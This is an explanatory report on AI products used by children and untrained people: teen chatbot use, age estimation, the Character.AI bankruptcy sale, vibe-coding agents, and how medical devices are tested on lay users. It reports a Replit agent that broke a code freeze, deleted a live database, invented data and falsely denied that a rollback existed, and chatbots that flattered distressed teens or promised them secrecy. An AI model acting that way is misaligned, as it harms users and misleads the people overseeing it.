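Still, some teenagers do use chatbots in place of people. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, about a third of teenagers who used AI companions had chosen to discuss something important with one instead of with a person, according to a summary by CHC. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 12% of children, and 27% of those who used AI daily, said they would ask a chatbot before an adult about their health or body. These are children's own reports, and some of the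 children might not have talked to an adult even without a chatbot. But the results suggest that chatbots have taken over part of what adults did.

An old safety argument can also fail when nobody loses a job, as happened when manufacturers put elevators in private houses. Chatbot developers likewise offered children a kind of conversation that they could previously have only with a person. A friend's mother or a sports coach can tell without an age check that they are talking to a child, and can phone someone for help.

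The case fits the pattern only in part. Gatekeeping has been lost, but no single operator removed it, which makes the loss harder to repair. NEDA could have kept its helpline open, whereas OpenAI has no former staff to bring back or job description to study, so it has to build the gatekeeping from scratch.

### How many minors use chatbots

The companies' age rules vary. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) notes that Character.AI was marketed to children as young as 13, while some other companion services claimed to be for adults but relied on users to report their own age. OpenAI has a version of ChatGPT for ages 13 to 17, so a 15-year-old is an intended user but a ten-year-old is not. By contrast, a 15-year-old riding alone in a Waymo in California is not an intended user.

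*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of teenagers. The table compares its results with Common Sense Media's two surveys. The 2025 figures come from CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*.

| Survey | Who answered | What they said they had done | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McClain and colleagues, autumn 2025 | 1,458 teenagers aged 13–17 | Used chatbots | 64% |
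| | | Used them to "have casual conversations" | 16% |
| | | Used them to "get emotional support or advice" | 12% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Teenagers aged 13–17 | Interacted with an AI companion | 72% |
| | | Did so a few times a month or more | 52% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 1,204 children aged 9–17 | Used AI chatbots | 67% |
| | Those aged 9–12 | Used AI chatbots | 58% |
| | Those who use any AI | Used it to discuss feelings or personal problems | 37% |

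The figures for personal conversations differ a lot. The 37% is a share of children who use AI, or about 32% of all children in the survey, which is still well above Pew's 12%. Wording probably explains much of the difference. A teenager who complains to ChatGPT about a friend has discussed a personal problem but may not think of it as getting emotional support. The 72% includes anyone who had tried a companion even once, and depends on what teenagers thought a companion was. Pew's 12% is the safer figure for emotional support, and is still equivalent to three or four students in a high school class of 30.

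More than half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot, which is the most awkward result for the companies. Not all of this use breaks a rule, since a parent may have been using it with the child. But Common Sense Media points out that people can use ChatGPT without an account, and a company that estimates age from account history has little evidence about those users.

Some parents also seem unaware that their teenagers use chatbots. In the Pew survey, about half of parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they used them. In the March 2026 survey, 44% of children said no parent had talked to them about using AI safely.

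### What the lawsuits allege

In late 2024, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had died by suicide that year, filed the first widely reported suit, which was against Character.AI. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the company has since settled several suits accusing it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. In a later article, Dupré reports that Setzer's mother accused the platform of sexually and emotionally abusing her son, and that the settlement terms are undisclosed. Because the company settled, no court decided whether the accusations were true.

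In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided their son to suicide. Insurance Journal (2025) reported a month later that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that he and Delaware's attorney general had shortly before warned the company of "serious concerns" about children's safety.

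The suits allege a similar sequence. A teenager talks to a chatbot over weeks or months, at first perhaps about homework or a story. The chatbot tends to go along with the user, even as the conversation turns to despair. The teenager comes to rely on it and confides less in other people. No adult finds out, because the conversation is private and the software does not alert anyone.

Other evidence makes each step plausible. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people often prefer to be agreed with, so this training can teach models to agree too readily, a tendency known as sycophancy. State attorneys general warned the industry about sycophancy in 2025, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off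 Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

The last step has the best survey evidence. Common Sense Media asked children who used chatbots whether one had ever said or shown them something that "wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone your age". About 17% said yes, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult about the most recent occasion.

Some chatbots have also encouraged secrecy. Two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes the chatbot as saying, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A human therapist could not promise this to a child, because therapists generally have to tell someone if a child is in serious danger.

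None of this establishes what caused a particular death, and the surveys do not help much either. In the March 2026 survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it rarely or never. Common Sense Media notes that lonely children may turn to AI for support, or that relying on AI may displace healthier ways of coping. Nobody has published a rate of serious harm among teenage users that can be compared with the rate among teenagers who don't use chatbots.

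OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the Californian suit. It said ChatGPT had urged the boy to seek help more than 100 times, and it blamed misuse of the product, noting that its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent. The first point concerns what caused the death, and a court would need the full conversations to judge it. The argument about terms is weaker from a safety engineering standpoint. Less than two years after ChatGPT's release in 2022, seven in ten teenagers in an earlier Common Sense Media survey had used some kind of generative AI. By 2024, a teenager using ChatGPT without asking a parent was reasonably foreseeable misuse, if it was misuse at all.

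### Keeping under-18s out of open-ended chat

In late 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company called its steps "more conservative than our peers", according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. This was a drastic change for a service with so many young users, and sensible given what the company knew. The restriction does not depend on a chatbot recognising distress during a conversation, which is the hardest part of the problem.

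The ban depends on knowing who is under 18. A year later, more than 2.1 million of Character.AI's 21 million US accounts were registered to minors. That figure leaves out teenagers who gave a false birth date, and the ban gave them a new reason to do so. Character.AI does not seem to have published an estimate of how many minors it failed to identify, or any evidence on whether those it identified stopped confiding in chatbots or moved to another service.

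### How OpenAI estimates age

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) describes its age checks. A model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as how old the account is, what time of day it is active, how its use changes, and the user's stated age. If the model classes the user as a minor, ChatGPT restricts content such as romantic role play and depictions of self-harm. OpenAI says it also applies the restrictions when it isn't confident of a user's age. An adult misclassified as a minor can have the restrictions removed by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

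TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who ended up in teen mode and saw the age check as an invasion of privacy. This is a real drawback, though they could still use ChatGPT in the meantime.

OpenAI's announcements give no error rates. The best available figure comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, which The Decoder summarises. The system misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time, and ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. If the rate applied to all of them, the system would misclassify about 12 million minors as adults. The figure leaked during a dispute over a planned "adult mode" with erotic content. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the mode, and the company postponed it. OpenAI may have improved the system since then.

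### Testing ChatGPT for Teens

In August 2026, OpenAI combined its protections in a mode described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). ChatGPT switches the mode on if a user gives an age between 13 and 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. The mode is meant to avoid romantic language and emotional dependence, and to remind teenagers to take breaks. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive notifications in some high-risk situations.

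The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, had already tested ChatGPT that summer and repeated the same prompts after the launch. It reported the results in October in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, based on more than 4,000 prompts:

- ChatGPT continued to refuse explicit sexual role play.
- It missed more than a quarter of the occasions when it should have referred a user to crisis support.
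- Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. None of these conversations led to an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations behind them.
- Test accounts registered to adults never switched to teen mode over many days, even after testers told ChatGPT they were 13 and it acknowledged this.

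The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it for now. The institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including companies whose products it evaluates, but says it has full control over its results. Its tests used accounts for invented teenagers, which may lack patterns found in real teenagers' accounts, such as a gap in use during school hours. The tests are therefore good evidence about what happens to a new account, but weaker evidence about the average teenager.

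The last result and the 12% figure could both be true. Many teenagers give their real age and are easy to classify. If the 12% includes them, the system could miss a far larger share of the teenagers who claim to be adults, whose ages OpenAI needs to estimate.

The missing alerts are more worrying. Fowler (2026) writes in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that even an hour of conversation about self-harm did not trigger one. An adult who heard a child say such things would not wait for several weeks of similar remarks before acting. OpenAI may want to avoid false alarms, which could embarrass a teenager or, in some homes, put them in danger. That is a reason to be careful about what an alert contains and who gets it, but it does not seem to justify giving a new account less protection than an old one. Alerts can also reach only parents who have linked their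 account to their child's, which requires knowing that the child uses ChatGPT.

### What regulators have asked for

In August 2025, 44 attorneys general asked AI companies to see children "through the eyes of a parent", in a letter published by their national association, NAAG (2025). This request is close to a description of gatekeeping, although it does not explain how software should do it. Fortune (2025) reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, then opened an inquiry into how chatbots interact with minors. An inquiry can collect internal figures, including error rates, but does not by itself require a company to change anything.

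California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to software and should take a break. These requirements are modest, and a 14-year-old who registers as an adult may never get the reminder. The law would protect more children if it also covered users the company has good reason to think are minors, such as those who have told the chatbot their age.

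### AI toys

Toy sellers know that their users are small children, so nobody has to estimate their age. The mismatch arises in the supply chain, when a toy company rents a language model that its developer built for adults and teenagers and puts it inside a teddy bear.

The US PIRG Education Fund tested several such toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, its yearly survey of toy safety. The worst results came from Kumma, FoloToy's bear, which ran on an OpenAI model. It told testers where to find dangerous household objects and discussed sexual topics in detail. Safeguards tended to weaken as a conversation went on, a problem OpenAI had acknowledged in ChatGPT. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access for breaking its rules. FoloToy withdrew the bear but soon put it back on sale after a safety review.

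PIRG tested only a few toys, and its testers deliberately raised difficult subjects. A four-year-old is unlikely to ask about sex the way the testers did, but might well ask about matches, and might talk to a toy bear for an hour.

OpenAI's age prediction would not have helped, because it examines the history of a ChatGPT account and the child has no account. OpenAI's customer here is the toy company, which is in a much better position to act because it knows the child's likely age and can test the whole product before selling it. A parent nearby could also step in, unless the toy is in the child's bedroom with the door closed.

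### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Three days later, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced that 40 attorneys general wanted protections for children in any sale (*Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026).

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed the day before Character.AI selected it as the opening bidder, offered $10 million for the platform and its users' chats. The judge made Character.AI reveal that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the bid. A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected on November 23. The buyer would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete data on request, and could have resold the chats. The Illinois Attorney General noted that the chats included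 conversations about self-harm and eating disorders with characters posing as therapists and physicians, and that Character.AI's policy had said it did not sell personal information for money.

The coalition also argued that the platform "cannot be transferred without the safeguards" that state consumer and companion-chatbot laws require (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The limits on under-18s were one company's decision, and a new owner trying to recover its investment might be tempted to relax them.

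Character.AI announced the results of its auction on December 2 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of over $32 million and will keep it running. Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. The states had objected separately to the Disney deal, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026). Both sales need the court's approval at a hearing on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete them around December 31.

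The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This is a substantial concession, which the states' objection probably helped bring about. But the announcement does not explain how Character.AI will decide which users are under 18. If the company relies on the ages users gave when they registered, the chats of a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 will go to the buyer. The states had also asked the court to protect chats that users wrote as minors, and someone who used the service at 16 may now be 18 and no longer covered.

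The buyer says it will maintain Character.AI's safety standards, but the announcement does not mention whether it will admit minors. A 16-year-old whose account disappears in the sale could open a new one the same day with an earlier birth year, and the new owner would have no record that the user is a minor.

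## Coding agents run by people who cannot code

Companies that sell coding agents have invited untrained people to use them, whereas Character.AI tried to keep minors out of open-ended chat. A coding agent is an AI system that writes software, runs commands and can put the result online. People can use one to build an app by describing it in ordinary language, without reading the code, which programmers call vibe coding. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, one of these companies, deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. He recovered the records, but other people's apps have exposed their customers' data, and restoring a backup does not make exposed data private again.

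People who cannot code are among the intended users of these agents. *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), an article from The Register in the AI Incident Database, reports that Replit promoted the story of an operations manager "with 0 coding skills" who built software for his company. Here, untrained staff take over a role that programmers used to hold.

### What programmers did besides writing code

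Programmers traditionally protected a project in several ways that a customer would never see:

- They kept test and live systems apart, trying out changes on a copy of the data so that a mistake did not touch real records.
- They made backups, stored them where the same mistake could not delete them, and knew how to restore them.
- They reviewed each other's code before release, partly to look for things that were missing, such as a check on who may read a record.
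- They knew which warnings mattered. Software produces many harmless warnings, and a programmer can ignore those but stop at one about deleting a table.

A person who wants an app has little reason to ask for any of this, because the app seems to work without it. A platform can supply the first two protections automatically, and scanners can do some of the reviewing. The ability to tell which warnings matter is harder to replace, because it depends on the person reading them.

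### How Replit's agent deleted a live database

Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. Fortune (2025) called him a software engineer, while TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* called him a venture capital investor. He clearly knew the industry, but SaaStr describes the project as vibe coding without a developer.

On July 12, 2025, he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours. About five days later he complained that the agent was hiding bugs by inventing data and reports. On the ninth day of the project, according to Tom's Hardware, he found that the agent had deleted the live database. The database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr.

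Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. His instructions also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). SaaStr says there were eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze, although The Register's article links them to invented records. Either way, the freeze was only text in a conversation, and nothing in Replit's software stopped the agent from running a command that violated it.

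According to SaaStr, the agent ran the destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. The agent wrote that it had panicked, but this is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The agent also falsely told Lemkin that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier state. He tried a rollback anyway and reported on July 19 that it had worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described the rollback feature.

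Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it "unacceptable" and announced several changes:

| Protection | What happened in Lemkin's project | What Replit changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate test and live data | One database served both, and SaaStr had not realised this | Separate databases by default |
| Backups | A rollback was available, but the agent told him it was not | One-click restore, and access to Replit's documentation for the agent |
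| Review before release | The agent ran commands without showing them first | A planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything |
| Knowing which warning matters | Lemkin at first believed the false message about the rollback | No direct replacement |

The agent was at fault, and it might have issued the same bad command with a programmer in Lemkin's place. But a programmer would probably have asked which database the agent could write to and looked up how to restore it. Lemkin told Fortune that the same things would have happened if he had known more about AI, but that he would have challenged the agent's message about the lost data.

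Separating the test and live databases is the most valuable change because it protects people who do not know they need it. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the feature was in beta that July, and Replit's *Production databases* now describes a separate live database for each published app. However, when a user publishes a new version, Replit applies any structural changes in the test database to the live one, including deleted columns and tables. A novice who lets the agent tidy up the test database could therefore still lose customer records by publishing.

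Backups can also fail if the same request can delete both them and the original data. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a founder who posts as lifeof_jer describes how a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted his company's live database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds, with a single request to the hosting provider.

### Apps that expose their customers' data

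Lovable, a competitor of Replit, also lets people build apps by describing them. Many of its apps run mostly in the visitor's browser, which sends requests straight to a database using a key that is public by design. The database therefore needs rules, known as row-level security, that limit which rows each visitor can read. If nobody has written them, a visitor can get the whole table by editing a request.

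Matt Palmer and a colleague at Replit wrote a script to look for this problem in 1,645 projects on Lovable's public showcase. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports that 170 of them, about 10%, had inadequate rules. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys, which act as passwords for other services. The script checked only homepages and did not log in, so it probably missed some exposed projects. However, showcase projects are not a random sample, and Palmer worked for a rival of Lovable. Palmer also reports that an engineer at Palantir, a data-analysis company, independently found the same flaw and extracted home addresses and the amounts people owed.

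Palmer's team suspected that many users did not understand the security settings, but their scan did not record who had built each app. A Lovable employee maintained one of the exposed sites, so inexperience cannot explain every case. Lovable added a security scanner in April 2025, but Palmer said it only checked whether an app had any security rules, not whether they were right. An expert might know that an app could pass with the wrong rules, but a novice could take a pass as a reason to stop checking.

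A larger audit, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026), found flaws in 182 of the 200 apps it examined (91%). The researchers collected 9,041 open-source apps written almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable, and took a random sample of 200 that were live on the web. AI auditors searched for flaws, and two of the researchers checked each candidate. They confirmed 1,186 flaws and rated about two-thirds of them high or critical.

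In one app, the agent left a note to add the password check later. Nobody added it, so anyone could log in to an account with just its email address. A programmer reading the code would almost certainly have noticed. More than half of the flaws came from security rules that the user had not mentioned and the agent had not applied. Another 6% came from steps that the agent left to the user, such as keeping a backup file out of a public code repository. One user published such a file, which contained customers' email addresses and scrambled passwords.

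The 91% is good evidence that these apps are unsafe to rely on. It does not show how much safer they would have been with a programmer in charge, because Deng and colleagues did not measure the users' skill or audit comparable apps by human programmers in the same way. A smaller scan in *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) found similar problems, including missing login checks, but covered only seven early products.

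Evidence on whether programming experience improves security is mixed. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) cites an experiment with 307 GitHub users in which security varied with years of experience, and another in which years of Java experience made no significant difference. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned, and one had trained before AI tools were common and the other after. Specific security knowledge and a habit of asking the AI about security seemed to matter more than seniority. The study is too small to settle this, but it suggests that putting just any programmer back in charge would not be enough.

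### Who bears the harm

The accident mostly harmed Lemkin, who had put more than 100 hours into the project, had chosen the tool, and could see at once that the data was gone. The executives in his database lost little when their records disappeared for a day or so.

A leak harms customers, who usually can't tell how an app was built and never agreed to the risk. The owner may not notice for months, because the app keeps working. Deng and colleagues found a live healthcare platform that exposed a large amount of customer information.

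This weakens Lovable's defence. The company disputes the official record of the flaw, the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. That is a reasonable way to divide losses between Lovable and its customers, but it does not protect the patients or shoppers whose data is in the apps. It also assigns a security task to people who are drawn to the product because they lack technical skills. A safety case for such a platform needs a separate risk limit for outsiders such as these patients and shoppers, like the one Bloomfield and colleagues set for autonomous vehicles.

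### Approval by people who cannot judge the request

The usual safeguard for a coding agent is to make it ask permission before each risky step. This helps only if the person is more likely to refuse a dangerous request than a safe one. Someone who can't tell them apart will refuse the same share of both. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. A person who approved requests at that rate without understanding them would stop only 3% of the dangerous ones. To stop half of the dangerous requests, they would also have to refuse half of the safe ones, which would make the agent nearly useless.

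A novice can ask the agent what a command does, but the answer comes from the same system that proposed the command. If the agent has misunderstood which database is live, its explanation will probably contain the same mistake. Approving commands also doesn't catch omissions, because the agent only asks for approval of actions it proposes. The Lovable apps leaked data because nobody had written a rule restricting access to it.

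Even people who can read code often approve requests carelessly. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that users could do without the interruptions. But the gap is so large that the automated check would probably still catch more dangerous commands than people would under better conditions.

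*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%, not significantly lower than for the others. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands without looking closely, so some professional habits seem to help.

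No published experiment appears to have given the same approval requests to trained programmers and to novices, and Anthropic did not split its results by skill. The comparison would be useful because the two groups may approve a dangerous command for different reasons, which need different remedies. Asking less often could help a programmer who has stopped paying attention after 50 requests, but a novice who does not understand the command would approve it even if it were the only request all day.

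Better wording might help novices somewhat. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports, from interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, that people decide whether to let an agent act by considering how risky the action is, how much it affects, and whether it fits the task. The paper recommends showing more clearly whether an action can be undone. Most people would understand "This will permanently delete 1,206 customer records" even if they could not read the command. But that message would have to come from software that had counted the records, not from the agent's own description.

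Having users write rules in advance seems to be worse than asking them each time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised an agent through a simulated day. When the agent asked about each action, they approved 40% of the actions that went beyond its task. In an initial sample of 94 people, those who wrote rules first blocked 25 percentage points less of this overreach.

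### Better agents and safer defaults

Trained programmers also delete databases by accident. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts code, deleted its live database, and the company lost about six hours of data. Agents run by professionals make dangerous mistakes too. At Anthropic, a Claude agent queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors, but the automated check stopped it. It is therefore fair to compare a novice using a modern agent with an ordinary programmer on a busy day, not with a perfect programmer.

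Agents are also much better in late 2026 than the one Lemkin used, although better models have not removed the security problem. Deng and colleagues recreated the situations in which 70 of their flaws had arisen and ran each one three times with different models and instructions:

| Setup | Runs in which the flaw came back |
| --- | --- |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Middle model (GPT-5.6 Terra), short request | 25.7% |
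| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol), short request | 26.2% |
| Middle model, detailed technical request | 45.7% |
| Middle model, request for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Middle model with added security instructions | 11.9% |

The detailed request led to flaws most often, apparently because the agent followed it literally instead of using its own judgement as much. A novice who copies technical instructions from the internet could therefore get a less secure app than one who asks in plain words. Adding a short phrase about production more than halved the rate of flaws, and a platform could add it to every request without the user knowing. In about a fifth of the runs that reproduced a flaw, the agent recognised the risk and went ahead anyway, often leaving a warning or a comment. A programmer might act on such a warning, but for a novice the platform should refuse to publish the app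 until the agent has fixed the problem.

For most novices, defaults like these will probably do more good than training. A course on database security would reach only the people who took it, while Replit's separate databases protect everyone who publishes an app. Before releasing a coding agent, a company could find out which defaults are missing by watching people with no training use it to build and publish an app. Makers of medical devices for home use already test their products this way.

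Anthropic made its automated check the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. It still recommends that users review high-stakes actions themselves, such as changes to a live system. A shop owner who doesn't code can't review them as a programmer could, even though the shop's only system is the live one. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

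## Medical products tested on untrained users before release

Some medical products are designed for untrained people to use in a professional's role, and their makers test them on untrained people before release. In such tests, children have used defibrillators in a mock cardiac arrest, nurses new to ultrasound have scanned patients' hearts with AI guidance, and a web application has determined who could take a cholesterol drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects a series of tests for these products. Since May 2025, an FDA rule has let software do part of a prescriber's work in deciding who can take a drug, but as of late November 2026 the agency had not approved any drug under that rule.

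### Sixth-graders with a defibrillator

A defibrillator delivers an electric shock that can restore a normal heartbeat. The operator of a manual defibrillator reads the heart's rhythm and decides whether a shock will help. An automated external defibrillator (AED) analyzes the rhythm itself and permits a shock only if it detects one that a shock can treat. The user sticks two electrode pads on the patient's chest and follows spoken instructions.

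In *Comparison of Naive Sixth-Grade Children With Trained Professionals* (Gundry et al., 1999), 15 children and 22 emergency medical technicians and paramedics used an automated external defibrillator (AED) on a manikin. The children got one minute of instruction, according to Clinica's *AEDs (automated external defibrillators) found to be child friendly*. CBS News reported that the instruction covered how to remove the pads and where to place them. The children took 90 seconds on average to deliver a shock, and the professionals took 67. All the children placed the pads acceptably and kept clear of the manikin during the shock.

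Without resuscitation, the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points a minute, so a 23-second delay might lower it by three or four points, and a five-minute wait for an ambulance would lower it far more. If 12-year-olds can do this well, most adults probably can too, at least in a calm room just after being shown how.

A real bystander may have had no instruction. Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, had 236 first-year medical students use AEDs in a mock arrest before and after brief instruction. If the patient is a small child, the AED needs a different setting, which adds a step that Gundry and colleagues did not test. Hansen, Løfgren and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of different methods to activate the pediatric mode*, had 90 untrained adults each try one of three designs for this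 step: changing the electrodes, using a special key or pressing a button.

In 2004, the FDA first allowed a company to sell a home AED without a prescription. Gust Bardy, one of the researchers behind the 1999 study, had told Clinica that wider public use could save up to 50,000 lives a year. He later led a trial, published in 2008, that followed about 7,000 people who had survived a heart attack, half of whom had an AED at home. Death rates in the two groups were almost the same, mainly because few participants had a cardiac arrest at home with somebody there to see it. Families and others used the AEDs on 32 people, with no documented inappropriate shocks. The early test correctly showed that ordinary people could use the machine safely, but it could not predict how often they would be present when someone needed it.

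### Nurses scanning hearts

To take an ultrasound picture of the heart, an operator presses a probe to the patient's chest and tilts it until the right part comes into view. Sonographers train for a long time to do this. In *Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices to Acquire Echocardiograms* (2021), Narang and colleagues tested software that guides the operator in moving the probe. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Amyloidosis*, a 2025 review, compares the software's guidance to turn-by-turn directions.

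Eight nurses who had never done ultrasound each used software to help them scan 30 patients who were already due for a heart scan at one of two US hospitals. A sonographer also scanned every patient, without the software. Five heart specialists judged whether the nurses' scans were good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle, fluid around the heart, and the size of the right ventricle. For each of the first three, 98.8% of the scans were good enough. For the size of the right ventricle, 92.5% were, which left 18 of the 240 patients without a usable scan for that assessment. The FDA authorised the software in February 2020, partly on the evidence from these nurses.

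Only eight nurses performed the 240 scans, so the study is better evidence about patients than about nurses. If one nurse in ten could not learn to use the software, a group of eight would still have a 43% chance of including none of them (0.9⁸ = 0.43). The nurses were also used to handling patients, and a specialist still interpreted the pictures. The software replaced the skill of positioning the probe, but not a sonographer's habit of taking extra pictures when something looks odd. The study does not support having patients scan themselves at home.

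Since every nurse had the software, Narang and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of the training. *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning* (Kumar, Baum and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at Stanford that addressed this question. *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a different AI system at hospitals in two countries, where inexperienced nurses were asked to capture ten views of the heart.

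Results from ordinary fieldwork are more mixed. *Implementing focused echocardiography and AI-supported analysis in a population-based survey in Lesotho* describes 16 nurses and nurse-assistants who trained for two days and then used cheap hand-held scanners. The AI analysed the images afterwards and did not guide the nurses as they scanned. It analysed 83.3% of the 754 uploaded files, and a cardiologist confirmed 81.9% of those results. After the cardiologist also reviewed files the software could not read, 87.5% of the total were usable. This is encouraging for a place with few heart specialists, but about one file in eight was unusable, and the survey relied on a cardiologist to catch the software's mistakes.

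### A web application in place of the prescriber

The third study replaced the person who decides whether a patient should take a drug at all. Statins lower cholesterol and the risk of heart attacks, but fewer than half of eligible patients take one. Companies had tried before to sell statins without a prescription, but regulators turned them down over concerns that people would take a statin they didn't need or couldn't take safely, according to PACE-CME's *Web application aids consumers in self-assessment of statin eligibility* (2024).

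People cannot feel high cholesterol the way they feel a headache. To decide whether someone should take a statin, a doctor estimates their risk from test results, age, blood pressure and other illnesses. In the TACTiC trial, a web application did this for rosuvastatin, a statin made by AstraZeneca. Participants typed in their medical history, cholesterol results and blood pressure, and the application showed them whether they qualified. Clinicians assessed the same people for comparison.

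AstraZeneca's *Technology-Assisted Cholesterol Trial in Consumers (TACTiC)* describes a trial of 1,196 people aged 20 to 75 that ran from July 2021 to March 2023. The application's result matched the clinician's for more than 90% of participants. Cleveland Clinic (2024), which led the trial, reported that 98% of those who entered the six-month treatment phase used the drug correctly, and that their LDL ("bad") cholesterol fell by 35%.

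The fall in cholesterol is good evidence that people took the pills, because it doesn't depend on what they told the researchers. But the trial had no comparison group of people who got statins from a doctor, so it can't show whether the application did better or worse than ordinary care. Doctors also prescribe statins to people who don't need them and miss people who do.

The choice of participants is a bigger limitation. Cleveland Clinic's *Web App Enables Safe, Effective Nonprescription Statin Use* reports that the trial focused on people who were likely to be suitable for a statin. Turning away unsuitable people is the harder part of screening, and an earlier study of the application tested this more directly. Cleveland Clinic's *Technology-Assisted Approach Shows Success in Pinpointing Candidates for Nonprescription Statin Therapy* reports that the application denied access to a high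 percentage of ineligible consumers. Together, the two studies make a reasonable case for the application, and a stronger one than TACTiC alone.

TACTiC also had few participants with limited literacy, 4.1% according to the American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* (2024), whereas national surveys put at least a fifth of US adults at a low literacy level. The literacy tests differ, but the gap is large, and the application depends on people understanding its questions.

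### How the FDA tests products for untrained users

The FDA's methods divide the problem into questions that a company can test separately, and not every product needs every test. For example, a plain tablet may not need a human-factors study, while an AED needs one but has no dose for the user to remember.

| Step | Question | What counts as failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use-related risk analysis | What could a user do wrong at each step, and how much harm could it cause? | The company overlooks a dangerous mistake, so no later test looks for it |
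| Label comprehension study | Do people understand the most important messages on the label? | Fewer people answer correctly than a target set in advance |
| Self-selection study | Given their own health, do people correctly decide whether the product is right for them? | Someone who should not use the product decides to use it |
| Actual-use study | Do people use it correctly at home over weeks or months? | They take the wrong dose, or carry on when the label tells them to stop |
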